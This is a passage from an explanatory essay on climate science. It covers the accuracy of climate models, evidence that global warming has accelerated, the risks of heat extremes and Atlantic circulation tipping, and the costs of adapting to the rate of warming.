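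Hansen's group later judged its forecast more strictly than the press had, finding in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 1996) that the model had somewhat overestimated the surface cooling. They also averaged the cooling after the five largest eruptions since about 1880 and found that it peaked at about 0.25 °C, while models typically gave about 0.5 °C for eruptions of this size.

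Their model was crude by modern standards. Each cell covered 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, roughly 900 by 1,100 kilometres at the equator, and ocean currents were fixed. It still correctly predicted the sign, timing and approximate size of the cooling, which is good evidence that modellers understand how the surface responds to a sudden forcing. It is weaker evidence about warming by 2100, because the response in the first few years depends only slightly on the climate's long-term sensitivity.

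### Newer models and the last two decades

Zeke Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (Skeptical Science, 2025) compares three generations of climate models with observed temperatures up to autumn 2025. Researchers ran the later generations more recently, so there are fewer years of observations to test them against.

| Models | Run around | Fit to warming since 1970 | Fit to roughly the last two decades |
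|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | About right | Too slow, with observations outside the models' 5–95% range |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow, with observations outside the range for the last 18 years |
| CMIP6, all models | 2020 | About 25% too fast | About right |
| CMIP6 without the "hot" models | 2020 | Close | Observations inside the range |

Older models fit the whole period better, while newer ones fit the recent part better. But the CMIP3 groups used measured forcing up to 2000, and the CMIP5 groups up to 2005. Most of the period their models fit well had already passed when they ran them, and the models warmed too slowly in the years they actually forecast. The full CMIP6 ensemble gets the last two decades about right partly because it includes hot models, which warm too fast over the longer period. Most of those two decades had also passed by 2020, so the ensemble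 had little left to forecast.

Hausfather thinks it is too early to say whether the hot models were right after all. Observed warming over the last 15 years was about 0.4 °C per decade, but that period began with a strong La Niña in 2011, and its last two years followed a moderately strong El Niño. Both make the trend look steeper.

Scientists have misread a short trend before. From 1998 to 2012 warming seemed to slow, and many people asked whether the models were too sensitive to greenhouse gases. Much of this "hiatus" came from natural swings in the climate, and some came from buoys replacing ships in measuring ocean temperature. The slowdown largely vanished within a few years. Observed warming now exceeds the CMIP5 projections by more than it fell short of them in 2012.

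### How fast is the world warming now?

Forster and colleagues used three statistical methods to separate human-caused warming from natural influences, then fitted a straight line through the last ten years of the result. This gave a rate of 0.27 °C per decade for 2016–2025, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C.

The observed warming rate over the same period, which includes natural swings, was 0.30 °C per decade. For 2010–2019, the observed rate was 0.37 °C per decade and the human-caused rate was 0.26 °C. The observed rate therefore fell by almost a fifth in six years, although the human-caused rate hardly changed.

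Simple statistics explain why short trends are so unreliable. If temperature scatters around the trend by *s* degrees from year to year, and each year's scatter is independent, then a trend fitted to *n* years has a standard error of about

10 × *s* × √(12 ÷ *n*³) °C per decade

If annual temperatures scatter around the trend by 0.1 °C, the standard error is 0.11 °C per decade for a 10-year trend but only 0.014 °C per decade for a 40-year trend. The errors in two consecutive 10-year trends combine to about 0.15 °C per decade, so an increase in the warming rate from 0.2 to 0.3 °C per decade would be too small to distinguish from noise. Temperatures in neighbouring years also tend to be similar, which makes the errors larger still. Detecting acceleration soon after it begins therefore requires reducing the scatter.

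### Subtracting the natural swings

Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), tried to do this.

1. They took monthly temperatures from five datasets and drew a smooth curve through each, using a 20-year window, as a first estimate of the long-term trend.
2. They subtracted the curve and compared what was left with three measured series: sea temperature in the El Niño region of the Pacific, volcanic particles in the stratosphere, and the number of sunspots, which tracks the sun's brightness. For each series they estimated how strongly it affects global temperature and after how many months.
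3. They subtracted these effects from the original temperatures, drew a new curve through the result and estimated the effects again. After four rounds the adjustments had settled to within 0.01 °C.
4. They tested whether the adjusted temperatures since 1970 fit a single straight line. As alternatives they tried a curve that steepens steadily and a pair of straight lines that meet at a break.

In the last step, a computer tests many possible dates for the break, so it will often find an apparently strong break in pure noise. Foster and Rahmstorf therefore simulated many temperature series without acceleration and counted how often chance produced a break as strong as the one in the observed data.

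With the original temperatures, neither alternative fit better than the straight line at 95% confidence. With the adjusted temperatures, both did in all five datasets, the steepening curve at more than 98% confidence and the pair of lines at more than 99%. The break between the two lines came in 2013 or early 2014. The rate of warming then rose from about 0.2 °C per decade to 0.34 °C in the British HadCRUT dataset, 0.36 °C in three others and 0.42 °C in the European ERA5 dataset.

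The result depends partly on two very hot years, 2023 and 2024. Without them, only two of the five datasets show a break at 95% confidence.

The evidence that warming has sped up is also stronger than the evidence for any particular new rate. A statistically significant result rules out the single straight line but does not show which alternative is correct. The steepening curve, fitted to the same data, gives a current rate of only 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, close to Forster and colleagues' estimate. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the pair of lines because it agrees better with trends over moving 10-year periods, but those short trends are noisy, though less so after the adjustment.

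### Objections to the result

In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) calls the methods generally sound but doubts how much they reveal about the future. Nobody can detect acceleration in the unadjusted temperatures, so the finding depends on the adjustment, which is imperfect. Foster and Rahmstorf accept that some of El Niño's effect may remain in the adjusted temperatures for 2023 and 2024. They also did not test what caused the acceleration.

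The lack of a signal in the raw data is the weakest of these objections, because the adjustment is meant to reveal a signal that noise would otherwise hide. The imperfect subtraction is more serious, because Foster and Rahmstorf treat the adjusted temperatures as exact measurements in their tests. The true confidence must therefore be lower than the 98 or 99% they report, though nobody has shown by how much.

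Lenssen also checked whether climate models simulate an acceleration, using CMIP6 models with a TCR in the IPCC's likely range. On average, they warmed by 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 and 0.30 °C per decade in 2013–2025. Warming in the models therefore speeds up at about the right time, though by less than Foster and Rahmstorf's estimate. Individual runs vary so much that the trends for the two periods overlap. The real Earth is in effect a single run, so its trend could easily be 0.36 °C per decade by chance.

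In a comment under Lenssen's article, Grant Foster explained that the paper's finding that the world will pass 1.5 °C by 2030 depends on warming continuing at the pace of the last decade. The finding is commonly misread as an unconditional prediction. Foster added that nobody he knows still believes in the old rate of slightly below 0.2 °C per decade.

### Estimates of 0.4 °C and above

Two later papers give higher rates. Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, cites one in npj Climate and Atmospheric Science that puts observed warming at 0.40 °C per decade for 2011–2025, double the 0.20 °C for 1971–2025. The higher figure adds little to the evidence because it covers the same 15 years that Hausfather warned about, with La Niña near the start and El Niño near the end. Sinclair notes a similar problem, that the years before 2011 include the supposed hiatus, and reports that Andrew Dessler would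 want perhaps 30 years of data before drawing a definite conclusion about acceleration. Thirty years from the apparent break in 2014 would be 2044, which is too late for anyone who has to choose the height of a sea wall now.

*The kinematics of global warming* (Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) uses a more flexible method and data up to August 2026. It lets the warming rate's acceleration drift gradually at random instead of assuming a steady curve or a single break. It estimates temperature, rate and acceleration together, along with the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. The current rate, averaged over the five datasets, is 0.45 °C per decade. On the same data, a steadily steepening curve gives 0.28 °C and a pair of lines gives 0.35 °C.

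They also tested the methods on artificial temperature series whose true warming rates they knew. Their own method had the smallest typical error in estimating the current rate in all five kinds of series, including those built from a steepening curve or a single break.

Yet the rate at the end of a record is hard to estimate, because no later data can correct it. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés fit their model to the average of the five datasets and get a 90% range of 0.35 to 0.61 °C per decade. Their method tended to show warming still accelerating in artificial series where the rate jumped once and then stayed constant. Their estimate also depends on how smooth they assume the warming path to be, and it is closer to the simpler methods' estimates when they use yearly instead of monthly data.

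All of these estimates use largely the same temperature records, so they don't independently confirm that warming has sped up. The later months do provide a small test of Foster and Rahmstorf's result, which used data up to 2024. With temperatures up to the summer of 2026, Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés's version of the two-line fit gives 0.32 to 0.39 °C per decade, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.34 to 0.42 °C earlier. The extra year and a half of data slightly lowered the estimated rate but did not erase the acceleration. By this August, the underlying warming, without natural swings, had reached about 1.42 °C.

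### Is there a cause that would last?

The leading explanation for the acceleration is cleaner air. Governments have cut sulphur pollution from power stations, factories and ships, and with it the supply of cooling aerosols. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that human-caused forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 in 2010–2019, mostly because aerosol cooling weakened. With the IPCC's best estimate of TCR, 1.8 °C, the later figure implies warming of

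1.8 × (0.6 ÷ 3.7) = 0.29 °C per decade

This agrees well with Forster and colleagues and with the screened models. For the same forcing to produce 0.36 °C of warming per decade, TCR would have to be 2.2 °C, which is high but within the IPCC's range. A rate of 0.45 °C per decade would require a TCR of 2.8 °C, well above that range. So unless forcing has grown much faster since 2019, an estimate as high as 0.45 °C probably includes some natural variation that the statistical methods failed to remove.

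Cleaner air can speed up warming only while it keeps getting cleaner. Forster and colleagues find that aerosol emissions are now falling more slowly, which has slightly reduced the rate of human-caused warming over the last three years. But warming from carbon dioxide alone is faster than ever.

The growth in Earth's energy imbalance is a reason to worry more. Forster and colleagues estimate that the imbalance averaged 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 and 1.04 in 2006–2025. Since 2001 it has grown by about 0.30 watts per square metre per decade according to ocean measurements and 0.44 according to satellites. Forster and colleagues call this increase faster than expected, and Douville and Allan found that most CMIP6 models underestimate it.

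Scientists measure the planet's energy imbalance separately from surface temperature, so it is the best independent evidence that the planet is gaining heat faster than before. It cannot establish how fast the surface is warming, because the ocean can carry extra heat downwards for a decade or more. If the imbalance has grown because cleaner air lets the planet absorb more sunlight, the effect will level off. But some of the extra absorbed sunlight comes from a loss of low cloud. If warming is causing that loss, the loss will continue and the climate is more sensitive than in most models. Forster and colleagues report that researchers are still investigating a rapid rise in the imbalance in 2023 and 2024. They also warn that agencies are retiring the satellites that measure it, which would make the next change in the rate harder to recognise.

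### What the forecasts are good enough for

Global warming is still within the range of the long-run forecasts. In 2021, the IPCC projected that under a scenario close to current policies, the world would warm by 0.16 to 0.36 °C per decade between the early and middle part of this century. Forster and colleagues find that 2016–2025 was 0.32 °C warmer than the decade before, which is near the top of that range. The models are slightly less accurate about where the warming happens. Land has warmed about 1.75 times as much as the ocean, while the CMIP6 models project a ratio of 1.4 to 1.7 by the end of the century. The global average understates the warming people have experienced, because they live on land, where warming has reached 1.81 °C.

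The disputed estimates of the current warming rate differ enough to shift the date the world reaches 2 °C by about a decade. Starting from 1.37 °C of human-caused warming in 2025, the world would reach 2 °C around 2048 at 0.27 °C per decade, around 2043 at 0.36 °C and around 2039 at 0.45 °C. Even the fastest of these rates is gradual in the sense that Henderson and Cochrane's argument requires, but a city that planned for 2 °C in 2048 would have nearly 40% less time to prepare if it came in 2039.

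## Looking for sudden changes behind a smooth global average

People can suffer sudden harm even while the global average temperature rises gradually. This can happen because harm begins at a threshold, because some places change far more than the average, or because part of the climate system tips into a different state.

### A fixed threshold under a rising average

If a town's summer temperatures follow a bell curve, the level of heat it used to reach once in 100 years is 2.33 standard deviations above the original average. As the average rises, this gap shrinks. The chance of passing the old level in any year is the share of the curve above it.

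| Rise in the average, in standard deviations | Remaining gap | Chance in any year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1% | 1 year in 100 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 9% | 1 year in 11 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 37% | 1 year in 3 |
| 3 | −0.67 | 75% | 3 years in 4 |

The average rises in equal steps, but the chance of a once-a-century hot summer goes up by 8 percentage points in the first step, 28 in the second and 38 in the third. If the town's summers have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C and the town warms by 0.4 °C per decade, each step takes 20 years. After 40 years, a summer that used to come once a century would come about every third year, within the 50-year building life that Henderson and Cochrane rely on.

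Climate models show the same pattern. *Quantifying the role of variability in future intensification of heat extremes* finds that the intensity of hot days rises in proportion to global temperature, but the chance of passing a fixed level does not rise proportionally. That chance grows much more in the tropics than near the poles, although the poles warm more. Tropical temperatures vary little from year to year, so a small warming there amounts to many standard deviations.

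A shift of about 1.2 standard deviations is enough to turn a once-in-50-years heat event into a once-in-five-years event. Li, Zwiers and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining the entire Earth system projections for more reliable climate change adaptation*, project that this will happen over 88% of the globe by late this century under SSP5-8.5. That scenario is now implausible, but they expect the change within about a decade over tropical oceans and arid land, where the choice of scenario matters much less.

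None of this guarantees more harm. If the town plants hardier crops and cools its hospitals as fast as the summers warm, its threshold for harm rises too.

### Why fast warming breaks records by more

In a stable climate, records become rare. After 100 years of measurements, each year is equally likely to be the hottest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1 in 100. A steady warming trend adds a second term, which Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, give for slow warming as roughly

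chance of a record in year *n* ≈ 1/*n* + *K* × (warming per year ÷ standard deviation)

where *K* changes only slowly with *n*. The first term shrinks as the years go by. The second lasts as long as the warming does, and disappears once temperatures have been stable for a while, however hot the world is by then.

The margin by which a heatwave breaks the record depends on the warming rate for a similar reason. Suppose the old record is 30 years old. If the area has warmed by 0.2 °C per decade, a heatwave today that is equally unusual for its time starts from a base 0.6 °C higher and beats the record by that much. At 0.5 °C per decade, it beats the record by 1.5 °C. After warming stops, the new climate soon produces extreme heatwaves of its own, which set the records that later ones have to beat. The worst days at a given level of warming are equally hot however fast the area reached that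 level, but faster warming makes them exceed anything people there have lived through by a wider margin.

In 2016–2024, all-time daily heat records on land were broken about 4.1 times as often as they would have been in a stable climate, according to Fischer and colleagues. By the end of the century, they expect this to rise to 7.3 times as often under SSP2-4.5, which is close to current policies, but to fall to 2.9 under the low-emission scenario SSP1-2.6. Under SSP1-2.6, the world would be hotter than today, but records would be broken less often because warming would have almost stopped.

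Some heat records will fall by very large margins. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (2021) estimates that, with high emissions, week-long heat that beats the old record by at least three standard deviations would occur somewhere in the northern mid-latitudes about every 6 to 37 years in 2051–2080. Emissions will probably be lower, so the interval will probably be longer. But a town prepared only for the worst heatwave on record would be unprepared for one of these, and the slow rise in average temperature can't be used to predict which year it will happen.

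### Where the models disagree

Climate models project fairly similar regional temperatures at 2 °C of global warming. Their projections differ much more for rain, soil moisture and fire, which also depend on how winds, clouds and plants respond. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these differences matter, using one run from each of up to 42 CMIP6 models.

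1. In each model, they found the first 30-year period that was at least 2 °C warmer than 1851–1900. This removes any disagreement about how fast the world warms.
2. They chose a hazard and the places where it does most damage, such as drought in the regions that grow most of the world's maize, wheat, soybeans and rice.
3. They averaged the change in the hazard over those places, which gave one number for each model.
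4. They ranked the models by that number and called the top 8% the worst case, which meant three models. For fire they had about half as many models and used the top 12%.

They then compared the worst models at 2 °C with the average of all models at higher levels of warming.

| Hazard and place | Range across models at 2 °C | Worst models at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Wettest five days of the year, in the densely populated areas where 90% of people live | 4 to 15% more rain | Above the 3 °C average, below the 4 °C average |
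| Frequency of drought years, in the main crop regions | From no change to a rise of more than 50 percentage points | 10 of 42 models well above the 4 °C average |
| Worst fire weather of the year, in forests | Fire weather index up by 1.5 to 6.5 | Four models above the 3 °C average, none above the 4 °C average |

A drought year here is one in which the soil is as dry as in the driest fifth of years before industrialisation. In the model with the worst result, such years go from one in five to more than seven in ten.

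Christian Franzke, an outside researcher, pointed out in Live Science's *Extreme wildfires, droughts and storms could happen even under moderate global warming* that the study compares extreme results at 2 °C with average results at 3 and 4 °C. The worst case at 4 °C could be worse than the worst case at 2 °C, so the study does not show that 2 °C is as dangerous as 4 °C.

The drought result needs the most care. Bevacqua and colleagues report that the range across models at 2 °C can be 12 times the gap between the averages at 2 and 4 °C. If the range is a little over 50 percentage points, those averages are only about 4 points apart, so a model at 2 °C can exceed the 4 °C average without being very extreme. The result mainly shows that nobody knows how dry the world's crop regions will become at either level of warming. Bevacqua and colleagues call for checks on whether the driest models are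 physically plausible. Soil moisture alone also doesn't account for irrigation or farmers' choices.

Still, this is a serious problem for the claim that gradual warming means gradual harm. Even a perfect forecast of global temperature would remove almost none of the uncertainty about drought. Extreme heat is easier to predict from global temperature. For the hottest day of the year in low-income countries, only the model with the most extreme projection at 2 °C of global warming reaches the average across models at 3 °C.

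Researchers have two reasons not to assume the worst everywhere. Combining the most extreme model for each location exaggerates the global range by 80 to 290%, because no single model projects such extreme results everywhere. The model with the worst projections also differs from one hazard to another. However, large projects that estimate crop losses and flood damage use only a handful of models, so they probably miss both the best and the worst projections. *Limiting global warming to 2C would not ‘rule out’ extreme impacts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a French climate scientist, who doubts that global rankings of models help with regional plans, because the model with the worst global projections may not have the worst projections for a particular region.

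### Narrowing a local forecast

Planners usually need projections for specific dates. An engineer designing a power line, for example, needs to know the weather in 2041–2060, whatever the global temperature is by then. Li and colleagues use the observed warming of 1971–2020 to estimate how warm the world will be in those years, then find the 20-year period in each model's simulation that matches that estimate. The Canadian model CanESM5 warms too fast, so they use its simulation of 2031–2050 to represent 2041–2060. They take rain, soil moisture and all other variables from the same 20 years, which keeps them physically consistent with each other.

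The researchers tested the method by treating each of ten models with low climate sensitivity as the real world and forecasting it with the more sensitive models. The average error in temperature fell by 40% and its variance by 43%. The gains were smaller for local extremes. Under SSP5-8.5, the variance across models fell by 22% for the hottest day of the year and by 18% for the wettest, which narrows the ranges by only about 12% and 9%. In a few places the range for rain became wider. The method removes disagreement about how fast the world warms, but most of the disagreement about local rain, as with drought, has other causes.

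Local observations can also show where warming is speeding up. In *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming*, Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés (2026) fitted a curve to temperatures since 1970 in each cell of a global grid and calculated the probability that it bends upwards. That probability exceeded 90% in 13.6% of the 2,592 cells using data up to 1990, and in 39.7% using the full record. Acceleration became clear earliest in parts of the high latitudes and is still uncertain in much of the tropics. Warming has slowed at one South Pacific location shown in the paper.

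The early figure means little, because chance alone would put roughly 10% of cells above 90% even if warming were accelerating nowhere. The later figure is well above 10%, but it probably overstates the area involved because grid cells get narrower towards the poles. Cells beyond 60° latitude make up a third of the grid but only 13% of Earth's surface. Bugajski and colleagues also used a single dataset and a smooth curve, which cannot show a sudden jump. Their result makes it likely that warming has sped up more clearly in some regions than in the world as a whole, mostly where few people live.

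### How the Atlantic circulation could tip

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty surface water north. In the far North Atlantic, the water loses heat to the air, becomes cold and dense, sinks, and returns south at depth. Salt helps it sink. If the current weakens, it brings less salt, so the northern water becomes fresher and lighter, less of it sinks, and the current weakens further. Past a certain point, this feedback can continue on its own.

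Researchers often describe a tipping point as a temperature. For the AMOC, the usual estimate is 4 °C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8 °C. But a system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to keep up, which is called rate-induced tipping. A marble in a bowl stays near the bottom if you slide the bowl slowly across a table, but it can fly over the rim if you jerk the bowl the same distance.

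van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found this behaviour in a full climate model. They raised carbon dioxide to about four times its preindustrial level at three different speeds.

| Rise in carbon dioxide, parts per million per year | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | AMOC still strong at 5.5 °C of warming |
| 2.5 | Collapse begins at 2.0 °C |
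| 5.0 | Collapse begins at 2.0 °C |

Carbon dioxide is now rising by about 2.6 parts per million a year. In the slow run, the deep Atlantic warmed and became lighter along with the surface, so surface water could still sink. Stronger evaporation and less meltwater from sea ice also made the Atlantic saltier. In the fast runs, the surface became lighter much sooner than the deep water, and the sinking stopped.

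In the slow run, warming was 0.03 °C per decade, about a tenth of the present rate. An ocean takes centuries to adjust, so warming that is slow for a city can still be fast for an ocean.

The 2 °C figure is much less certain than the effect of speed. Van Westen and colleagues used only one model. They added 450,000 cubic metres of fresh water per second to the North Atlantic throughout their simulations, because they think the model is too stable without it. When they added 180,000 cubic metres per second instead, the AMOC recovered under a medium-emissions scenario in which it had collapsed with the larger amount. The collapse was also slow by human standards, since the sinking driven by the surface almost stopped about a century before the current itself became very weak.

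### Is the Atlantic circulation already weakening?

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms, but not on whether it has weakened since about 1850. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, too short a period to separate a human-caused trend from internal variability.

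Those measurements are mixed. ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) summarises data from four lines of instruments moored across the ocean. Over the past two decades, the deep flow has declined consistently along the western side, but the circulation has strengthened along the eastern side, so the total has changed less than the western figures suggest. For earlier periods, researchers rely on indirect signs such as patterns of sea temperature, and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) argues that the AMOC has not weakened.

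Forecasts also conflict. Under SSP2-4.5, the CMIP6 models project a weakening of 32 ± 37% by the end of the century, a range that includes a slight strengthening. Valentin Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to models that match observations, especially of surface salinity, and got 51 ± 8%, as the Greek newspaper To Vima reports. climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) praises their method for having the lowest error when they left out each model in turn and predicted it from the rest. It also mentions a study from the previous year in which models with less weakening fit observations best.

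Two teams compared similar models with observations and reached opposite conclusions about which models to trust. The margin of ±8 points is too narrow because it covers only the error within one method, not the uncertainty about which method to use. A large weakening by 2100 is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

The probability that the current will collapse is even less certain than the probability that it will weaken. Some researchers have looked for early-warning signals, such as the current taking longer to recover from small disturbances. The June workshop judged these signals unfit for real-world use, partly because they give too many false alarms. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes a simpler approach: run a model many times and count the collapses. In one earlier experiment, the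 current collapsed in 2 of 10 runs, which suggests a probability of 20%. But with so few runs, the true figure for that model and scenario could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### Ice sheets and the rate of sea-level rise

Ice sheets also have feedbacks. As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, it sinks to lower altitudes where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland. Floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, and warm seawater melts the shelves from below. When a glacier retreats down the slope, its front is thicker and stands in deeper water, so more ice flows out and the retreat can continue even if the ocean stops warming.

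Passing a tipping point in an ice sheet need not cause a sudden change. Losing most of the sheet would probably take many centuries, but the loss would be hard to stop once it was under way, and the sea would keep rising long after temperatures had levelled off.

Global sea level rose by about 1.3 millimetres a year in 1901–1971 and 3.7 in 2006–2018, according to the IPCC's 2021 report. Under SSP2-4.5, the report projects a likely rise of 0.44 to 0.76 metres by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, or roughly 5 to 8 millimetres a year on average. The IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres under SSP5-8.5, or about 20 millimetres a year, because ice sheets might break up in ways that researchers do not yet understand well. The sea would still rise gradually from year to year, but a wall built for half a metre of rise would be too low long before 2100, and the residents of whole districts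 might have to move.

### Abrupt shifts in current models

The AMOC and the ice sheets are the most discussed cases, but smaller parts of the climate can also change suddenly. In *Assessment of Abrupt Shifts in CMIP6 Models Using Edge Detection*, Terpstra, Falkena and colleagues (2025) searched 57 models for such changes, in simulations where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. They adapted a method for finding the edges of objects in photographs to find the places and times where a climate variable jumps. They counted a jump as abrupt if it was more than about four times the usual variation and took place within a decade or so.

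Of the 57 models, 48 had at least one large abrupt shift. By 1.5 °C of warming, six of the ten parts of the climate system studied had shifted abruptly in several models. These included Arctic sea ice, snow cover on the Tibetan Plateau and the sinking of water in the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland. Monsoons, on which far more people depend, showed almost no abrupt shifts.

The models agree much less about any particular shift. In the subpolar gyre, 24 models had an abrupt change in at least one variable, but in different places and at different levels of warming. The count also depends on how abruptness is measured. The depth of mixing in the gyre is the best direct sign of sinking, and Terpstra and colleagues found abrupt shifts in it in 11 models, but in only 3 with an older formula. Models with a higher TCR had more shifts, and some of those models warm too fast.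 Many of the shifts are in ice or snow in thinly populated regions, and Terpstra and colleagues did not test whether the shifts were reversible.

So sudden regional change is a normal result in current models, even while their global average temperature rises smoothly. We cannot tell from the search which change to expect, and it leaves out the ice sheets, whose movement these models do not simulate.

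### What the ice cores show, and why models may be too stable

The chemical record of temperature in Greenland's ice shows about 25 sudden warmings, called Dansgaard–Oeschger events, during the last ice age. Greenland warmed by roughly 5 to 16 °C each time, usually within a few decades. Changes in sea ice and the AMOC probably caused these events. The global average temperature changed far less, partly because Antarctica tended to cool while Greenland was warm.

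These events are an imperfect guide to this century. Ice sheets then covered Canada and Scandinavia, and sea ice spread far south in the Atlantic. When that sea ice retreated, the ocean released a great deal of heat into the air, and much less ice is left today to have the same effect. The best-known events were sudden warmings, whereas people now fear a collapse of the AMOC that would cool northern Europe. Evidence that the AMOC shut down completely during past cold periods is weaker than researchers once thought, according to MacGilchrist and colleagues, although its strength almost certainly changed.

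Older warm periods are no better a match. Around 56 million years ago the world warmed by 5 to 8 °C over a few thousand years, while carbon entered the air at most about a tenth as fast as it does today. Katrin Meissner, who directs the climate research centre at the Australian university UNSW, asks what a much faster release might do, a question that can't be answered directly from any past event.

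There are reasons to think climate models are too stable to fill this gap. In the model that van Westen and colleagues used, the AMOC tips only when it receives about 65 times as much fresh water as Greenland's melting now supplies. They attribute this to persistent errors in models and think the real AMOC is closer to tipping. Meissner adds that global models simulate the flow of seawater under ice shelves poorly and show too little polar warming in simulations of ancient hot climates. Modellers also test models mainly against the past century or so, when no large part of the climate tipped, so a model that is too stable can still pass.

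Climate models can overestimate or underestimate the risk of abrupt change. Models that warm too fast produce too many abrupt shifts, and a model can place a threshold too low as easily as too high. But for the AMOC and the ice sheets, the known faults mostly make models too stable, so a simulation without an abrupt shift is weak evidence that none will occur.

### Stating the trend and the jump separately

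A forecast that combines gradual warming with a possible jump in one average can mislead. Suppose, using purely illustrative figures, that a port in north-west Europe expects 1.5 °C of warming over 50 years, but there is a 10% chance that a collapse of the AMOC will leave it 5 °C colder than that. The average forecast is then 1.0 °C of warming, which matches neither outcome. A planner who used it would slightly underestimate the likely warming and make no preparation for cooling.

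It is better to record a range for the smooth trend, such as 0.11 to 0.34 °C per decade for the world under the Medium scenario, separately from the probability of a jump. That probability needs to be recorded with the jump's size, the date by which it would begin, the scenario it assumes and how long it would take. It may have to be as rough as "between 1 and 20%", and it can be revised without changing the range for the trend. How long the jump takes matters because a port can change what it builds next if a current fades over a century, but it would have only the few days' warning of a weather forecast before a heatwave far beyond any earlier record.

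## Comparing the speed of warming with the speed of adjustment

Because farmers can change seed every year, warming of 0.27 °C per decade may cost them almost nothing. The same warming may leave a dam's owner with a structure built for the wrong climate, since a dam may stand for a century. Economists disagree about the total cost of such adjustments, which depends mainly on how quickly people replace what they own, how soon they notice a change, and how freely they can move.

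### Is gradual change cheap?

Early studies assumed that farmers would keep growing the same crops as the climate warmed. In the 1990s the economist Robert Mendelsohn and his co-authors rejected this as a "dumb farmer" model and instead compared farmland rents in warm and cool districts. Farmers in each district have long since chosen crops that suit its climate, so the differences in rent reflect the value of each climate to people who have fully adapted. *Costs of adjustment to climate change* (Quiggin and Horowitz, 2003) reports the resulting estimate that 2.8 °C of warming would change US farm rents by between −4.9% and +1.2%.

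This method measures only the equilibrium cost. Moore reports in *Learning, Adaptation, and Weather in a Changing Climate* (2017) that Mendelsohn's group also expected the cost of replacing capital to be small because the climate changes gradually.

Quiggin and Horowitz argue instead that adjustment costs are the main cost of climate change. They argue that warming helps farming where it is too cold and hurts it where it is too hot, so the equilibrium gains and losses largely cancel in the world total. Adjustment costs do not cancel, because a farmer whose barn is in the wrong place loses money whether the new climate is better or worse.

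Their central result concerns the speed at which capital can shrink. They assume that owners cannot move a barn or an irrigation system, only let it wear out:

capital this year ≥ (1 − share that wears out) × capital last year

Suppose 2% of the barns in a district wear out each year. If warming reduces the number of barns the district needs by 1% a year, owners can replace only half of the worn-out ones and lose nothing. If the number falls by 5% a year, barns with decades of use left will stand empty. Adjustment costs therefore appear when warming reduces the need for capital faster than the capital wears out, and they grow with the rate of change. This is a more exact version of Henderson and Cochrane's point about buildings, and it makes their conclusion depend on how the two rates compare.

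The claim that equilibrium gains and losses cancel is much less secure. Quiggin and Horowitz themselves cite Horowitz's estimate, from a comparison of 156 countries, that 1 °C of warming would lower world GDP by 2.8%, which is a large equilibrium cost. Gains in a cold, rich country also don't remove the harm to a hot, poor one.

Kelly, Kolstad and Mitchell (2005) agreed with Mendelsohn that replacing capital is cheap when change is gradual, but thought that slow learning could be expensive. *Adjustment Costs from Environmental Change Induced by Incomplete Information and Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, describes a firm that does not know that the odds of good and bad weather have shifted. The firm updates its beliefs after each year's weather and loses profit until those beliefs match the new odds. The researchers applied this model to corn, using US county data. Moore reports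 that in their work learning took decades and imposed significant costs.

### Silos, dams and forests

Quiggin and Horowitz's main example is grain storage in Australia. They assume 2.5 °C of warming over 50 years, which moves the grain-growing zone about 500 km farther from the equator, or 10 km a year. A storage site works best for farms within 25 km, so one at the edge of the zone is in the wrong place after about three years, even though the site should last several decades. They estimate very roughly that early replacement would raise the long-run capital cost of grain storage by 50%.

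The warming rate in this example is almost twice today's global rate of 0.027 °C a year. At today's rate, the zone would move about 5 km a year, and the site at the edge would be badly placed after about five years. New crop varieties could slow the retreat further, as Quiggin and Horowitz acknowledge. But even if the zone moved much more slowly, the site would be badly placed before a structure built to last 40 years wore out.

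Dams show why the direction of change hardly matters. A dam supplies less water and power if less rain falls above it, and its owner may have to strengthen it against larger floods if more rain falls. Nobody can say whether the world's future rainfall will suit dams better or worse than today's, so a study of equilibrium costs would put the expected loss at about zero. That estimate would omit the losses at existing dams, which were built for the old rainfall.

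Trees raise a similar problem, since foresters typically fell planted trees after 20 to 40 years and the climate has to suit them throughout. Quiggin and Horowitz cite work by Sohngen and Mendelsohn in which a warmer climate eventually makes US forests more productive. In versions where existing trees die back and foresters have imperfect foresight, the cost of adjustment outweighs that long-run gain.

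### A simple model of rate and lag

The next model is an illustration with round numbers, not an estimate. Let *r* be the warming rate in °C per year and *L* the adjustment lag in years. People then live with buildings, crops and habits that suit the climate of *L* years ago, so

gap = *r* × *L*

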